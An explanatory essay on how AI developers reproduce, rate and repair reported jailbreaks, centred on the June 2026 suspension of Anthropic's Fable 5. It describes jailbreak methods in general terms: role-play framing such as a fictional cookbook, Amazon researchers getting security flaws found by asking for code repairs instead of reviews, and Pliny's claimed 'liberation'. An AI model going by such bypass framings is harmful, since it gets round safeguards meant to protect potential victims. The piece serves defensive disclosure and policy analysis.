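After a red team gets the sourdough recipe out of the bakery's bot, it still has to help the bakery stop the next customer from getting it. The tester reports the jailbreak privately, an engineer reproduces it, and someone rates its severity. The engineers then repair the safeguard, check that the bot still answers ordinary questions about bread, and attack it again with variations of the original trick.

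### From a report to a repair

A useful report gives the exact messages, the model and its settings, the full answers and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a jailbreak that worked once may fail the next time. Hughes and colleagues found that text prompts worked 30% of the time on average when they were sent again. At that rate, an engineer who tries a reported prompt five times has about a 17% chance of seeing five refusals and wrongly dismissing the report. Ten tries reduce the chance to about 3%.

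The engineer also has to find out which model produced the response. Claude Fable 5 diverts some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation may show text from Opus 4.8.

After rating the jailbreak on a scale such as the Frontier Model Forum's, the developer chooses a repair. Blocking the exact wording is quick but easy to get round. Retraining a classifier on many versions of the attack covers more of them and leaves the model itself unchanged. Retraining the model might remove the cause, but it can also change how the model handles unrelated requests. If the fault is in the surrounding software, like one in Anthropic's 2025 prototype, engineers can fix it like any other bug.

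The team needs to test the repair on harmless requests that resemble the attack, since a new filter is most likely to block these by mistake. It also needs to test the repair on variations of the attack that the engineers haven't seen. If the testers write 200 variations and release 150 for training, the other 50 can show whether the repair works beyond the training examples.

### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

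When a jailbreak gets past refusal training, engineers have no lines of code to inspect for the cause. In an ordinary program, they can usually find the lines that cause a flaw, change them and explain why the attack no longer works, although patches sometimes fail or break something else.

Suppose a customer got the bakery's secret recipe by asking the bot to fill in a missing page of a fictional cookbook. If the bakery blocks every message that mentions a cookbook, the next customer can ask for a page from a baker's diary, because the bot still prioritizes finishing a story over keeping the secret. Llama 3 probably resisted famous jailbreak prompts because of a similarly narrow repair.

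Retraining can also undo an earlier repair, because the same parameters affect many refusals. An update meant to make the bot a better storyteller might bring back a role-play attack that the bakery fixed last year. An ordinary update should do much less damage than the harmful examples Qi and colleagues used to remove Llama-2's refusals, but a developer can't assume it is harmless. The safest course is to keep every old attack and rerun it on each new version.

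0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, describes a test of this kind in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. Of the jailbreaks in its collection, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the test was over, so 11 is a minimum. The newer models resisted more of the known attacks, but checking whether any attacks that had stopped working started working again would require results for each attack, not just totals.

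### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one narrow jailbreak took Anthropic's most capable public model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

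*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what followed. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

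Accounts differ on why Jassy raised it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up on a call arranged to discuss something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. The government set a 90-minute deadline, and at 5:21 pm in Washington Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no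 reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides describe that day differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* said the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national-security threat.

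Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. In The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, officials say they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access, but officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency were already pressing for export controls.

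Albergotti's source says suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That version had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards is an odd reason to restrict it.

### What Amazon's researchers found

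Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who wrote it, founded the company and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report to review, and she appears to be the only outside expert who had read it.

The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. Both descriptions are accurate, a common difficulty with dual-use requests.

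Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company's 30 June account adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no capability beyond what other models already offered.

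This comparison relies on Anthropic's account. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that several other models could review code in a similar way, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter therefore supports the general claim about other models but can't confirm that they found the same flaws.

A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico. That would confirm that the technique worked, which Anthropic doesn't deny, but not that Fable 5 gave an attacker anything other models couldn't.

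### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. An attacker could keep trying, but Anthropic says whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says found the same flaws, so some users may still get much the same help. This is harmless if Anthropic is right about the severity, but it also means that the repair may have changed less than one would expect from the 99% figure.

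Moussouris had predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. The extra false positives in routine coding and debugging partly support her prediction. Anthropic gives no figure for them, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the extra false positives.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's public explanation was more reserved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their reaching people who shouldn't have them.

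The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, which the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

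### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawal

Anthropic argues that no company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, told The Washington Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." The suspension also took a useful tool away from people who repair software and from customers whose work had nothing to do with security.

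The government had a reasonable argument too. Officials had to judge the report quickly, and Anthropic itself had described the hacking skills of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Customers would lose some work if officials withdrew a safe model, but nobody could undo the attacks a dangerous model had helped with if it stayed online. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down and that the government needs the power to demand this in an emergency.

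This is a good argument for a pause of a few days to check the facts. It is a much weaker argument for a suspension of more than two weeks, because the most important check was simply to give the same code to other models and compare the results.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. It says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. An executive order of 2 June had given officials 60 days to design a process for choosing which models to examine more closely, so that process was not ready. In July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

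Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to act as it did. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress and officials had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Another problem, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is that the order may target outputs that don't exist yet, and the department has said that merely potential access doesn't count as a release.

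Even clear legal authority would not have shown whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, Amazon had invested in Anthropic while selling competing models, and some officials already distrusted the company. An outside laboratory with Amazon's report and access to several models could have tested the main factual claim without relying on any of these parties. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. This should leave officials better informed next time, but the public may still have to rely on other people's accounts.

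### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

Amazon could reach Anthropic and the treasury secretary directly, but most testers have no such contacts. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describe these testers' options in AI Frontiers. Both men have reported jailbreaks and would benefit if companies treated testers better, so they are not neutral, but much of what they describe is in the companies' published terms.

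OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A tester has to be accepted into the program, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit findings to the company, which grades them by criteria the tester can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid testers from disclosing even a repaired jailbreak without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

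After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Anyone can submit a finding, tell other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down a model over hacking. That is plausible, but the subject may also matter, because software companies can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed, while leaked instructions for a weapon have no equivalent fix.

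Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. For reports, Google relies on tools inside its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that these tools let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method behind it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

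Gleave says that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Developers have a reason to underrate a jailbreak, because a severe one is embarrassing, and testers who want a bounty or a reputation have a reason to overrate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their criteria and let testers appeal to an independent expert.

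Testers also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to punish people who look for security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not apply if the company has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak by accident may therefore decide it is safer not to report it.

### Why developers want secrecy

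Developers have a good reason to keep an unrepaired jailbreak secret, because anyone who reads about it can use it. AI Frontiers suggests that companies may also leave reports unanswered to protect themselves legally, since legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. This is a guess about motives, and a report could also go unanswered because the safety team is overworked.

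Keeping jailbreak reports secret carries risks. A tester who can't get an answer or fair payment may publish the technique or sell it on a black market, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged. Secrecy also prevents the public from learning how many jailbreaks testers have reported to a company and how long the company took to fix them.

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, at a research institute in the United States, has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to every affected company and, as a compromise, published them after an agreed delay. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on the companies' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body that would also grade jailbreaks, pay testers and publish repair times.

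Delaying publication protects users less well from jailbreaks than from software flaws. People who install a software patch are usually safe from the published attack, but a published jailbreak may reveal a mechanism that still works with different wording or on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and let testers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline. Other researchers would lose some useful detail, but that seems a fair exchange for letting the public know that the model was jailbroken.

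### Pliny the Liberator's claims

Some jailbreakers skip private reporting and announce their results on social media. The best known goes by the name Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model using several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers in Pliny's screenshots, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Anthropic also said that Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals without defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms. Getting past the model's refusals is still a jailbreak of the model, even if the complete system holds. It does not show whether any of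 the answers were dangerous, and the evidence on that consists of the screenshots and Anthropic's own review of them.

0DIN blames this jailbreak for the suspension, but the accounts from Anthropic, the White House and reporters' sources all point to Amazon's report instead.

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak technique and to be withholding it pending disclosure. Withholding the details is responsible if the technique works, but it means outsiders cannot test the claim. The claim should count as unproven until the affected developer or an independent tester reproduces the technique on a range of requests.

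### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. They can keep using those copies, and a jailbreak that worked on them will still work.

Most of the repair cycle is therefore impossible for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can't add a classifier to a copy on someone else's computer, ban its user or see that an attack is under way. A company that offers the model as an online service can do all of this on its own service, but an attacker it blocks can download the model and run it without the filters. Delaying publication of a jailbreak doesn't work well either, because the developer can use the extra time to fix only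 future versions.

Government orders have the same limit. *Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that within about a day of the Fable 5 order, two Chinese companies released powerful open models, including a coding version of Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a model that no American official could withdraw.

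Red-teaming is still useful for open-weight models, but most of it has to happen before release. A developer that finds a serious weakness at that stage can retrain the model, remove dangerous knowledge from it or decide not to publish it. After release, a red team can warn the model's users and help the developer improve the next one.
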